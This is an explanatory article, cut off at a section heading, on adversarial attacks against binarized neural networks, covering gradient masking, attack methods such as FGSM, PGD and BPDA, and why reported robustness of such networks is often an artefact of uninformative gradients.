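# Adversarial attacks on binarized neural networks: real robustness or hidden gradients

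## Binarized networks, adversarial attacks and gradient masking

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights, and usually activations, take only two values, normally −1 and +1. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and activations are the numbers each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. An ordinary, or full-precision, network stores both as floating-point numbers, typically 32 bits each.

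Engineers developed BNNs to save memory and power. By 2017 researchers were also asking whether these networks are harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. This is hard to test because binarizing the activations destroys the gradient information that standard attacks use. When an attack on a BNN fails, there may be no adversarial example to find, or there may be many that the attack can't find without useful gradients.

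### From 32 bits to one

Storing each weight in one bit instead of 32 makes the stored weights 32 times smaller. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier whose 61 million weights take up 249 MB. At one bit per weight, they would take up about 8 MB, which a small device can hold.

Binarization also simplifies the arithmetic. A network mostly computes weighted sums, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the products. If inputs and weights are all −1 or +1, and the hardware stores +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, then a product is +1 exactly where the two bits agree. The XNOR operation marks the agreeing positions, and the popcount instruction counts them. With $n$ inputs and $p$ agreements, the weighted sum is $2p-n$, so the hardware doesn't need to multiply inputs by weights. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux,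 Hubara and colleagues, 2016) puts the size of a 32-bit floating-point multiplier at about 200 slices (the basic blocks) of a programmable chip, against one slice for an XNOR gate. The paper's digit classifier ran seven times faster on a graphics processor with a binary routine than with an unoptimized ordinary one. In a separate test on large matrix multiplications, the binary routine was 3.4 times as fast as Nvidia's tuned library.

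Binarization reduced accuracy only slightly on small benchmarks. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, Courbariaux and colleagues reported test errors of 0.96% and 1.40% for two versions of their network, compared with 0.94% for a full-precision network from the literature. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their errors were 10.15% and 11.40%, compared with 7.62% for the best full-precision result they quoted. Nearly all the early work on attacking BNNs uses these two datasets.

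### One layer, written out

A layer of a network with binary weights and activations computes

$$a_k=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{W_k^{b}\,a_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta\right),\qquad W_k^{b}=\operatorname{sign}(W_k),$$

where $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ is +1 if $z\ge 0$ and −1 otherwise. The formula reads from the inside out. The layer takes the activations $a_{k-1}$ of the layer before it and forms weighted sums with the binary weights $W_k^b$. Batch normalization then subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ (both recorded during training), multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Finally the sign function cuts the result down to one bit. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write the layer in essentially this way, except that their activations are 0 and 1, which makes no difference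 to what the network can compute.

After training, $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are constants, so the normalization and the sign function together compare a unit's weighted sum with a fixed threshold. For positive $\gamma$, the unit outputs +1 if the sum is at least $\mu-\beta\sigma/\gamma$, and −1 otherwise. Negative $\gamma$ reverses the comparison. A change to the input that moves no unit's sum across its threshold therefore has no effect on the output.

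The first and last layers are exceptions. The first layer reads pixel values, which are not binary. The last layer omits the sign function and outputs one real-valued score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

### Weight-binarized and fully binarized networks

Courbariaux's earlier method, *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015), produces a weight-binarized network, in which weights are −1 or +1 but activations stay real-valued and pass through the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$. Rastegari and colleagues' Binary-Weight-Networks also binarize only the weights, but they replace each filter $W$ with $\alpha\operatorname{sign}(W)$, where $\alpha$ is the average absolute value of the original weights. Binary weights reduce memory use by a factor of 32, but computation is only about twice as fast, since real-valued additions and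 subtractions remain. A fully binarized network also has binary activations, and Rastegari and colleagues report that this makes convolutions about 58 times faster, measured by the number of high-precision operations.

To an engineer these are two points on a scale of savings. To an attacker they are different objects. Most attacks need the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input $x$, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes. Leaving out the scale factors of batch normalization, the chain rule gives it as

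$$\nabla_x L = W_1^{b\top} D_1\, W_2^{b\top} D_2 \cdots W_K^{b\top}\,\nabla_{\text{logits}} L ,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation function at the units of layer $k$. In a weight-binarized network those slopes are 0 or 1, as in any ReLU network. The binary weights enter as constants, and it does not matter to the attacker that a sign function once produced them. The gradient is exact and usable.

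In a fully binarized network, every $D_k$ contains slopes of the sign function. This function is flat on both sides of zero, so its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A single such layer makes the whole product zero.

For example, a unit with weights +1, −1, +1, a threshold of 0, and pixels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 has a weighted sum of 0.1. With a ReLU, the unit outputs 0.1 and its gradient is (+1, −1, +1), so an attacker can tell that darkening the outer pixels and brightening the middle one will lower the output. With a sign function, the unit outputs +1 and its gradient is (0, 0, 0), which gives the attacker no direction. But the sign unit is no more robust than the ReLU unit. Moving each pixel by 0.04 in the same directions lowers the weighted sum to −0.02 in both, which flips the sign unit's output to −1.

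Training has the same problem because it also uses gradients. Courbariaux and colleagues avoided it with the straight-through estimator, which applies the sign function in the forward pass but replaces it with the identity (within a clipped range) when computing gradients.

### Attackers, budgets and methods

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example $x'$ as an input that is close to the original image $x$ but that the network assigns to a class other than the true one. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty$. The attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, experimenters commonly set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.031 on CIFAR-10, which is eight of the 255 steps of an 8-bit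 pixel. The MNIST budget can be larger because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and people can easily read a digit through a good deal of grey. Some attacks instead measure the number of altered pixels ($L_0$) or the Euclidean distance between the two images ($L_2$).

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes can do damage because their effects add up. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight, so the total grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Binary weights do not remove this effect. A first-layer unit connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of −1 and +1 has $m=1$, so an attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$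 can move its sum by as much as 78.4, provided every pixel can shift by the full 0.1 without leaving its range.

From this account came the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

with $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the true class. It computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues got a simple linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test images, and a deeper network 89.4%. The sign function in this formula belongs to the attack and has nothing to do with binarization, but it matters what it does with a zero. The usual numerical libraries return 0 for the sign of 0, so against a gradient of zeros FGSM hands back the original image.

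Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips the result back into the set of images the budget allows. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may run the attack several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and restarted PGD 100,000 times on each image. The runs ended at different points but at very similar values of the loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the standard test. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so it gives no assurance of robustness where the gradient is uninformative, because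 each PGD restart then amounts to one random guess.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to the input. Its $L_2$ version minimizes the squared distance from the original input plus a weighted penalty that stays positive until the logit of the attacker's chosen class exceeds all the others.

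All of these are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute anything that can be derived from them. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but adversarial examples tend to carry over from one network to another. The attacker can therefore train a substitute on the target's outputs, attack the substitute with FGSM, and submit the resulting examples to the target. This is called a transfer attack. The white-box assumption is realistic for BNNs. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) had in mind networks running on embedded devices, which an attacker can buy and reverse-engineer.

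### What a failed attack proves

Suppose an experimenter runs PGD on 100 test images that a network classifies correctly and finds adversarial examples for 20 of them. Those 20 images are vulnerable, since each adversarial example can be checked. For the other 80, we know only that PGD found none with those settings. The adversarial accuracy is 80%, but the share of images that have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

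Proofs work from the other side. For a given image and budget, an exact verifier either proves that no permitted change alters the correct class or returns a counterexample. If it finishes its proof on 50 of the 80 images and runs out of time on the remaining 30, the verified accuracy is 50% and the true figure lies somewhere between 50% and 80%. In general,

$$\text{verified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{adversarial accuracy}.$$

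A new attack can only lower the upper bound on the right-hand side, provided the experimenter counts an image as lost once any attack has succeeded on it. More time or a better solver can only raise the lower bound on the left. Carlini and Wagner describe evaluation in terms of these bounds, and add that proofs are much harder to obtain and that a weak attack leaves an upper bound too loose to be useful. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, whereas an attacker needs only one that does.

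Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, showed how loose an attack's upper bound on robustness can be. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then used stronger attacks against the same defence and found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

Running the same attack with the same budget on a BNN and a full-precision network doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because each result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and one bound may be looser than the other. If PGD leaves one network at 5% accuracy and the other at 80%, the first figure can overstate robust accuracy by at most five points, but the second could be far too high.

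### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients mislead an attack or give it no direction to follow. Another term in the literature is obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues reserve for defences whose construction makes the gradient fail. They distinguish three types of obfuscated gradients, and BNNs can show all three.

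Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because an operation has no useful derivative or because of numerical instability. The sign function in a fully binarized network is a clear example. Stochastic gradients arise when the network, or a transformation of its input, changes at random on each run. An attack that samples the gradient only once then gets the gradient of a network that will have changed by the next step. Some BNNs draw their weights at random and so have this property. Vanishing and exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues found them in defences that unroll into extremely deep computations, but they do not require depth. Galloway and colleagues suspected that plain BNNs produce logits so large that the softmax saturates and its gradient shrinks towards zero. This cause is separate from the sign function, so an attacker who deals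 with only one of the two may still fail.

Several symptoms give masking away, each of them a result that could not occur if the attack were working properly.

- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more.
- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
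- More steps do not help. An attack that keeps the best point it has found should gain from further steps, at least until it levels off.
- A very large budget does not bring accuracy to zero. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none.

Most of the list comes from Athalye and colleagues, who report that every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one of the behaviours they describe. The item about further steps appears in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), which also includes a milder form of the budget test, that attack success should rise as the budget grows. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports a case where the budget test detected a problem.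 PGD with an unlimited budget failed to reduce the accuracy of a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, to 0%, which can only be a failure of the attack.

Passing checks for gradient masking is weaker evidence than failing them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist of common evaluation flaws, but calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and adds that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy every one.

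When an attack on a BNN fails completely, the failure is easy to spot. If the attacker's software returns the exact gradient of a fully binarized network, PGD never leaves its starting point, and without a random start the measured accuracy is the same at a budget of 0.01 as at a budget of 1. But the code that trained the network usually contains a straight-through estimator, and an attack run on that code uses the substitute gradient even if the experimenter didn't ask for it. The attack then moves and accuracy falls as the budget grows, so the curve can look ordinary while the measured accuracy is still a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

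## The claim that binarized networks resist attack

Galloway and colleagues, who presented their paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018, believed they were the first to evaluate BNNs formally against adversarial examples. They had reasons to expect the networks to hold up well, and put together the reasons make an argument with three premises:

1. Adversarial examples exist because neural networks are too linear.
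2. Binarization makes a network less linear. It also regularizes the network, meaning that it limits how closely the network can fit accidental details of the training data.
3. BNNs are hard to train, and whatever makes a network hard to train also makes it hard to attack.

Therefore a BNN should resist adversarial examples.

### Linearity

The first premise is Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that attacks work because many small pixel changes add up inside a weighted sum. Galloway and colleagues called it the most compelling explanation proposed so far. Ordinary networks are close to linear, almost by design. The ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and engineers who use a curved activation function such as the sigmoid try to keep it in its nearly straight middle part. Binarized networks use the sign function, which is far from linear and so appears to address the problem.

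But the jump comes after the sum, so small pixel changes still add up, as in the earlier three-pixel example. Similarly, a linear classifier that separates two classes by whether a score is above or below zero already decides by taking the sign of a linear function. Building that sign into the network as a last layer removes the gradient but leaves every decision, and so every adversarial example, unchanged.

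A deep BNN's logits are constant over small regions of the input space and jump at the edges, so a small enough change to an image has no effect on them. But robustness depends on how far the image is from the nearest region with a different class, and the flatness of the regions doesn't determine that distance. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a related kind of model, which replaces multiplication with binarized inputs and memory look-ups. The model's discreteness creates regions where the output can't change, but it doesn't guarantee robustness globally.

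Galloway and colleagues also plotted the logits for one handwritten digit as they increased the size of an FGSM perturbation. The full-precision network's logits changed roughly linearly. The BNN's logits hardly changed at the perturbation sizes used in the attacks, which fits the second premise, but they too changed roughly linearly at much larger sizes. The plot follows only the direction that FGSM chose, so if the gradient was poor, the flat logits may mean only that FGSM chose a bad direction.

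*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) lists several explanations for adversarial examples besides linearity. Overfitting may leave the boundary between classes too close to the data, or the large number of input dimensions may make networks vulnerable. Networks may also learn patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people, and an attacker can alter these patterns without anyone noticing. A BNN trained on the same images would presumably learn many of the same patterns, and its sign function would not remove them.

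### Regularization

A weight that can only be −1 or +1 has much less freedom than a floating-point number, so binary weights could plausibly regularize a network. Galloway and colleagues looked for this effect in a toy network that learns the logical AND of two inputs. They judged that the decision boundary matched the true function better with a binarized hidden layer. But when they doubled the number of hidden units, the network still learned a reasonable boundary while its derivative almost disappeared. The toy problem is far from image classification, but it also shows how a network can classify sensibly while leaving a gradient attack almost no gradient to follow.

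Weight-binarized networks allow a more direct test because their weights are restricted but their gradient is still usable. If restricting the weights made networks robust, these networks should be robust too. Bernhard and colleagues trained both kinds of BNN on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 0.03. Besides FGSM, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does, and SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the network's outputs on randomly altered inputs. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the last row has no budget.

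| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Full-precision | Weight-binarized | Fully binarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 88% | 79% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% |

Binarizing only the weights did not improve robustness. Only the fully binarized network, where the exact gradient is zero, resisted FGSM and BIM, and it lost most of that advantage when the attack changed. Repeating the FGSM step didn't help the attacker, which is a common symptom of gradient masking. When Bernhard and colleagues used two bits instead of one for weights and activations, accuracy under BIM fell from 66% to 6%.

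Bernhard and colleagues concluded that quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, gives no robust protection, and that quantized activations cause severe gradient masking. Other papers nevertheless cite their FGSM and BIM figures as evidence of resistance. Their attacks came from public code and were not adaptive, but were different enough from one another for the results to disagree. The binarized networks kept some of their advantage, most visibly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where SPSA left the fully binarized network at 40% accuracy and the full-precision one at 1%. Bernhard and colleagues took this as a sign that the loss of a binarized network is difficult to optimize over. Since 40% is an upper bound, it could also include some real robustness, which these attacks can't distinguish from the difficulty of optimization.

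### Hard to train, hard to attack

Galloway and colleagues state the third premise in their conclusion: for BNNs, "difficulty in training leads to difficulty when attacking". Both tasks require getting a gradient through the sign function, but training has to find weights that work for tens of thousands of images at once, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and only has to move one image across one boundary. Their BNNs also trained successfully, reaching an error of about 2% on MNIST, against about 1% for the full-precision networks, so the straight-through estimator must pass on a good deal of useful information.

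Galloway and colleagues' own results cast doubt on the premise. In one comparison, a BNN and a full-precision network were within 1.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy on clean images, but the BNN kept 29.5 points more accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 9.0 points more under JSMA, which alters a small number of pixels. The researchers asked why bad gradients would hurt an attacker so much more than they hurt training. For JSMA, they blamed the attack's method of changing pixels in pairs, which is noisy on a binarized network.

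Even if the premise is true, it concerns only how hard the search is for gradient descent, so it doesn't help against an attacker who searches in some other way. Difficult training can also hinder the defender. *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports improved robustness for a BNN on MNIST, but it also reports that BNNs are difficult to train on adversarial examples, a defense called adversarial training, and gain little from it.

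### The white-box results

For their main experiments, Galloway and colleagues took a small convolutional network from a software tutorial and trained it on MNIST for 15 epochs. Its first layer had 64, 128 or 256 filters, and later layers had twice as many. They compared a full-precision version with two binarized ones. The plain BNN had binary weights and activations in its hidden layers but a floating-point first layer. The scaled BNN added a small learned multiplier, around 0.01, in the hidden layers. They computed gradients for both BNNs with the straight-through estimator, in training and in the attacks.

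The table gives the accuracy of each version under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, averaged over four training runs. The perturbations in the transfer column come from a substitute network.

| Network | White-box FGSM (64 / 128 / 256 filters) | Transferred FGSM (64 / 128 / 256 filters) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 22% / 18% / 17% | 79% / 78% / 73% |
| Plain BNN | 59% / 70% / 78% | 46% / 55% / 39% |
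| Scaled BNN | 15% / 11% / 16% | 51% / 56% / 54% |

With 256 filters, the plain BNN kept 78% accuracy under white-box attack, while the full-precision network kept 17%. Judged by these figures alone, binarization would look like a strong defence.

The scaled BNN contradicts this explanation and shows that binarization as such did not protect the plain BNN from FGSM. Its hidden weights are still −1 or +1, its activations still carry one bit, and it is just as discontinuous as the plain version. If these three premises explained the 78%, the scaled network should have done about as well, but it kept 16%, one point less than the full-precision network.

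One multiplier per layer mostly changes the size of the numbers in the network, but very large logits can make the gradient FGSM uses vanish. Galloway and colleagues measured logits about four times larger in a plain BNN than in the scaled one. They trained the two BNNs separately, so the networks may differ in more than their gradients. But the scaled BNN was also more accurate on unaltered digits, with about 1.2% error against 2.3%, so it is hard to argue that the multiplier damaged what the network had learned.

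Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the plain BNN had a smaller lead, but it lasted longer. Galloway and colleagues ran the targeted version, which tries to push each test image into each of the nine wrong classes. For the first 10 to 20 iterations, the binarized and full-precision networks did about equally well. After 100 iterations, nearly all the full-precision networks had fallen to zero accuracy, while the plain BNN with 256 filters had 22%, and it still had 19% after 1,000. By then the attack had taken about a hundred times as long as training the networks, which Galloway and colleagues considered a substantial effort for the attacker.

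But without a perturbation budget, some change to the input will always fool the network, so the 19% measures how often the search failed to find one. The size of the successful changes would be evidence about robustness, but Galloway and colleagues tabulated it only for their BNNs.

Bernhard and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10, successful Carlini-Wagner examples lay an average Euclidean distance of 0.78 from the original for the fully binarized network and 0.58 for the full-precision one. That looks like a modest but real gain. They also ran ZOO, which estimates the gradient by slightly changing individual pixels. It failed far more often against the fully binarized network, but when it succeeded, the average distance was only 0.10. These may well have been the easiest images, so the figure doesn't represent the whole test set. Still, it suggests that the Carlini-Wagner attack sometimes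 stopped well short of the nearest adversarial example.

### Why the transfer results are a warning

For the transfer test, Galloway and colleagues trained a small ordinary network as the substitute, using the target's outputs for 150 images and altered copies of them.

A white-box attacker could use the same substitute model, so knowing the weights should never make an attack weaker. The full-precision network fits this expectation, with 17% accuracy under the white-box attack and 73% under transfer. The plain BNN shows the reverse at every width, and at 256 filters its accuracy is 78% under the white-box attack but 39% under transfer. The transferred images lie within the same perturbation budget, so white-box FGSM missed most of the adversarial examples it could have found. Such examples exist for at least 61% of the test set, counting the roughly 2% that the network misclassified without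 an attack.

The effect of width supports the same conclusion, because larger BNNs looked more robust only under white-box attack. As Galloway and colleagues widened the plain BNN, its white-box accuracy rose from 59% to 78%. Its accuracy under transfer attack showed no such rise, and the widest network did worst.

For comparison, *AERIAL* (2026) examines networks that decode brain signals and store their numbers in 8 bits, and it reports the pattern one expects when gradients work. Direct attacks left one such network at 22.57% accuracy, only slightly below the 22.78% left by attacks computed on its full-precision counterpart.

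The full-precision network's lead of 73% to 39% in the transfer test does not show that it is more robust, because white-box FGSM lowered its accuracy far below 73%. At 256 filters, the lower of each network's transfer and white-box figures gives an upper bound on its accuracy under attack of 17% for the full-precision network, 39% for the plain BNN and 16% for the scaled BNN. All three figures come from a one-step attack, so a better attack could lower any of them. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues tested transfer only against the scaled BNN, and the two kinds of network were nearly level, at 20 to 21% for the BNN and 22 to 23% for full precision.

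Galloway and colleagues saw most of these problems themselves. They treated the 78% as an outlier that needed explaining, and compared plain BNNs with defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner had broken. Besides the masking from oversized logits, they suspected that the discontinuities also masked gradients, and they thought this second kind was harder to overcome. They concluded that binarization had not substantially improved robustness to single-step attacks, and based their main claim on networks that draw some weights at random. For binarization in general, they claimed better robustness against some attacks and, at worst, performance on a par with full precision. The claim of parity fits their adversarially trained networks but not the plain ones, which did much worse than full-precision networks under transfer attacks.

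### Later reports of resistance

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) adapted standard attacks to handle vanishing gradients and reached near-perfect success rates. Later studies still reported that binarized networks resist attack, but most of them used attacks that had not been adapted.

The broadest comparison, *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tested seven binarization methods and full precision under ten standard attacks, none of them designed for BNNs. It divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so that less accurate networks were not at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, PGD left the full-precision network with 7.9% of its clean accuracy and the seven BNNs with between 0% and 4.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the BNNs kept more of their accuracy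 under PGD than the full-precision network did, between 5.7% and 26.3% compared with 2.5%, but the budget was only 0.003. At 0.03, white-box attacks reduced the BNNs' accuracy to zero.

If binarization itself made networks robust, its effect should not reverse from one dataset to another. Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The full-precision network did better under PGD with 6,000 training images per class, but the BNN did better with fewer. The BNN also did better when they cut both networks to an eighth of their width. These results suggest that BNNs have an advantage when data or capacity is limited, which is roughly what we would expect if binarization acts as a regularizer. However, the PGD attack in these tests was not adaptive, so the shift could also occur because gradients guide the attack better in some of the trained networks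 than in others.

Zhao and colleagues also found BNNs more robust under several attacks that only query the network. The largest gap came from an evolutionary search that uses only the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network kept 38% and every BNN kept at least 78%. They tentatively suggest that a BNN's decision depends on a smaller part of the image, which an attacker with a fixed number of queries is less likely to find but a white-box attacker can find easily. If so, adversarial examples still exist for BNNs, but attackers need more queries to find them.

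*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, concludes that quantization gives some resistance both to attacks that use gradients and to attacks that don't. The researchers trained networks at bit widths from 1 to 16 and used five attacks from a public toolbox without adapting them. Under FGSM on MNIST, the 1-bit network kept 85% accuracy and the full-precision network kept 34%. The paper attributes this gain to gradient masking. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified random image and moves it step by step towards the original, reduced the 1-bit MNIST network's accuracy to 0%.

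The paper's argument for real resistance is that coarse activations filter out small changes, so successful attacks need more distortion. Its CIFAR-10 results don't fit this explanation. A 1-bit activation is the coarsest filter possible, and a 16-bit activation, with 65,536 levels, hardly filters at all, yet under FGSM the 1-bit network kept 14% accuracy and the 16-bit network 37%. Something other than coarseness must be affecting the results. The quantization method also clips activations to a fixed range at every bit width, and clipping can cut off gradients too, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

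The distortion figures are mixed as well. After 15 iterations of the Boundary Attack on MNIST, the average Euclidean distance was 6.3 for the 1-bit network and 5.5 for the full-precision network, which supports the claim. But it was only 3.2 to 4.6 for the networks with 2 to 16 bits, so they took less distortion to fool than the full-precision one. The images for the 1-bit network were still visibly distorted after 1,000 iterations. The paper presents this as evidence that the network really is insensitive to small changes. This is the study's best evidence, but the images would look much the same if the attack's random walk had got stuck.

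More recent work mostly concerns networks with 2 to 8 bits, where the effect is weaker. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks keep more accuracy than 32-bit ones at small budgets, then lose it faster as the budget grows. It attributes this to distorted gradients and numerical instability, which are faults in the attack. The same study generated adversarial patches, which are conspicuous altered areas rather than faint noise, on a 32-bit network and found that they also worked on the low-bit networks without being fitted to them. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a finding by Costa and colleagues that 8-bit networks on small devices withstand some attacks better than full-precision networks, but criticizes their study for only applying existing attacks directly.

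*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls the apparent resistance of heavily quantized networks a false sense of security, and states that transfer attacks often work better on them than on full-precision networks. The evidence on transfer to BNNs is more mixed. Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between fully binarized networks and others, and that the gradients of the two kinds of network pointed in almost unrelated directions. Zhao and colleagues found that examples made on a full-precision network had little effect on BNNs, while examples made on one BNN worked well on another. The substitute that defeated Galloway and colleagues' plain BNN was trained on that BNN's outputs, and the attack had a budget ten times as large. An attacker who uses an off-the-shelf full-precision network may well fail against a BNN, but one who can query the BNN, or train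 another like it, has a much better chance.

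## Attacking through the sign function with a substitute gradient

A transfer attack uses the gradient of another network. An attacker who has the BNN's weights can attack more directly by keeping the network and replacing only the slope of its sign functions. Nearly every published gradient attack on a fully binarized network does this, although few of the papers present it that way, and the attack's success depends on which replacement slope is chosen.

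### One neuron by hand

Take a single unit with weights (1, −1, 1, 1), pixels (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and a bias of −0.3, which is a constant added to the weighted sum. The sum is

$$0.6-0.5+0.2+0.1-0.3=0.1,$$

so the unit outputs +1. As with the sign unit in the earlier three-pixel example, the exact gradient is zero, and FGSM returns the input unchanged.

The unit is nevertheless very close to flipping. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\delta$ against the sign of its weight, the sum falls by $4\delta$ and reaches zero at $\delta=0.1/4=0.025$. In general, the step needed to reach zero is the size of the sum divided by the total absolute weight, as long as no pixel hits the end of its range. A step of 0.03 gives pixels (0.57, 0.53, 0.17, 0.07) and a sum of −0.02, so the output becomes −1.

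If the bias is 1.6 instead, the sum is 2.0, the output is +1 and the exact gradient is again zero. But now no image with pixels between 0 and 1 can flip the unit, because even the worst one, (0, 1, 0, 0), has a sum of 0.6. A unit that flips at a change of just over 0.025 and a unit that never flips therefore have the same gradient, so you can't tell from a zero gradient how far an input is from the decision boundary.

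The gradient of the weighted sum with respect to its inputs is the weights. The sign function, applied last, removes this gradient, but an attacker can restore it by using a substitute gradient for the sign function.

### The straight-through estimator

The usual way to put it back is the straight-through estimator from training. With $z$ for the weighted sum and $q=\operatorname{sign}(z)$ for the output, the clipped version that Courbariaux and colleagues used sets

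$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\cdot\mathbf 1_{|z|\le 1},$$

where the last factor is 1 if $z$ lies between −1 and 1 and 0 otherwise. This amounts to differentiating a different function, the "hard tanh", which rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side. The idea goes back to lectures that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2012, and the clipped form is still in use: *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) defines it in the same way. A survey, *Binary Neural Networks* (2020), points out the drawback that activations larger than 1 in size get no update, and adds that in practice people also use the plain identity, which never blocks the gradient.

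In the example the sum is 0.1, so both versions give the attacker the weights, (1, −1, 1, 1), multiplied by the gradient from the layers above. If the loss rises when the unit's output falls, FGSM lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, and a budget of 0.03 is enough to make the sum negative.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Athalye and colleagues turned this trick into a general attack, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker picks a differentiable function that resembles the troublesome layer, runs the true network forward, and uses the stand-in only when computing derivatives. They treat the straight-through estimator as a special case. Suppose a defence first passes the image through a preprocessor $g$ that barely changes it, so that $g(x)\approx x$, and then classifies the result with an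 ordinary network $f$. The derivative of $g$ should then be close to that of the identity, and the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Keeping the forward pass exact ensures that the real network has misclassified any image counted as a success. It also gives better gradients. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. A possible reason is that the substitute changes the values passed to later layers. In the neuron example, a smooth tanh outputs about 0.1 where the real unit outputs 1, so later layers would receive values that never occur in the real network, and the attacker would be increasing the loss of a different model.

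Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues broke, is closely related to a BNN. It replaces each pixel with a row of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like Galloway and colleagues, its designers wanted to break the linearity of the network. They reported that the encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%.

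This does not guarantee the same result on a BNN. The argument for BPDA depends on the substitute being similar to the real function, and the sign function only roughly resembles the identity, since it outputs 1 for both 0.1 and 25. A deep BNN applies the sign function at every hidden layer, whereas thermometer encoding has steps only at the input.

### What "PGD on a BNN" usually computes

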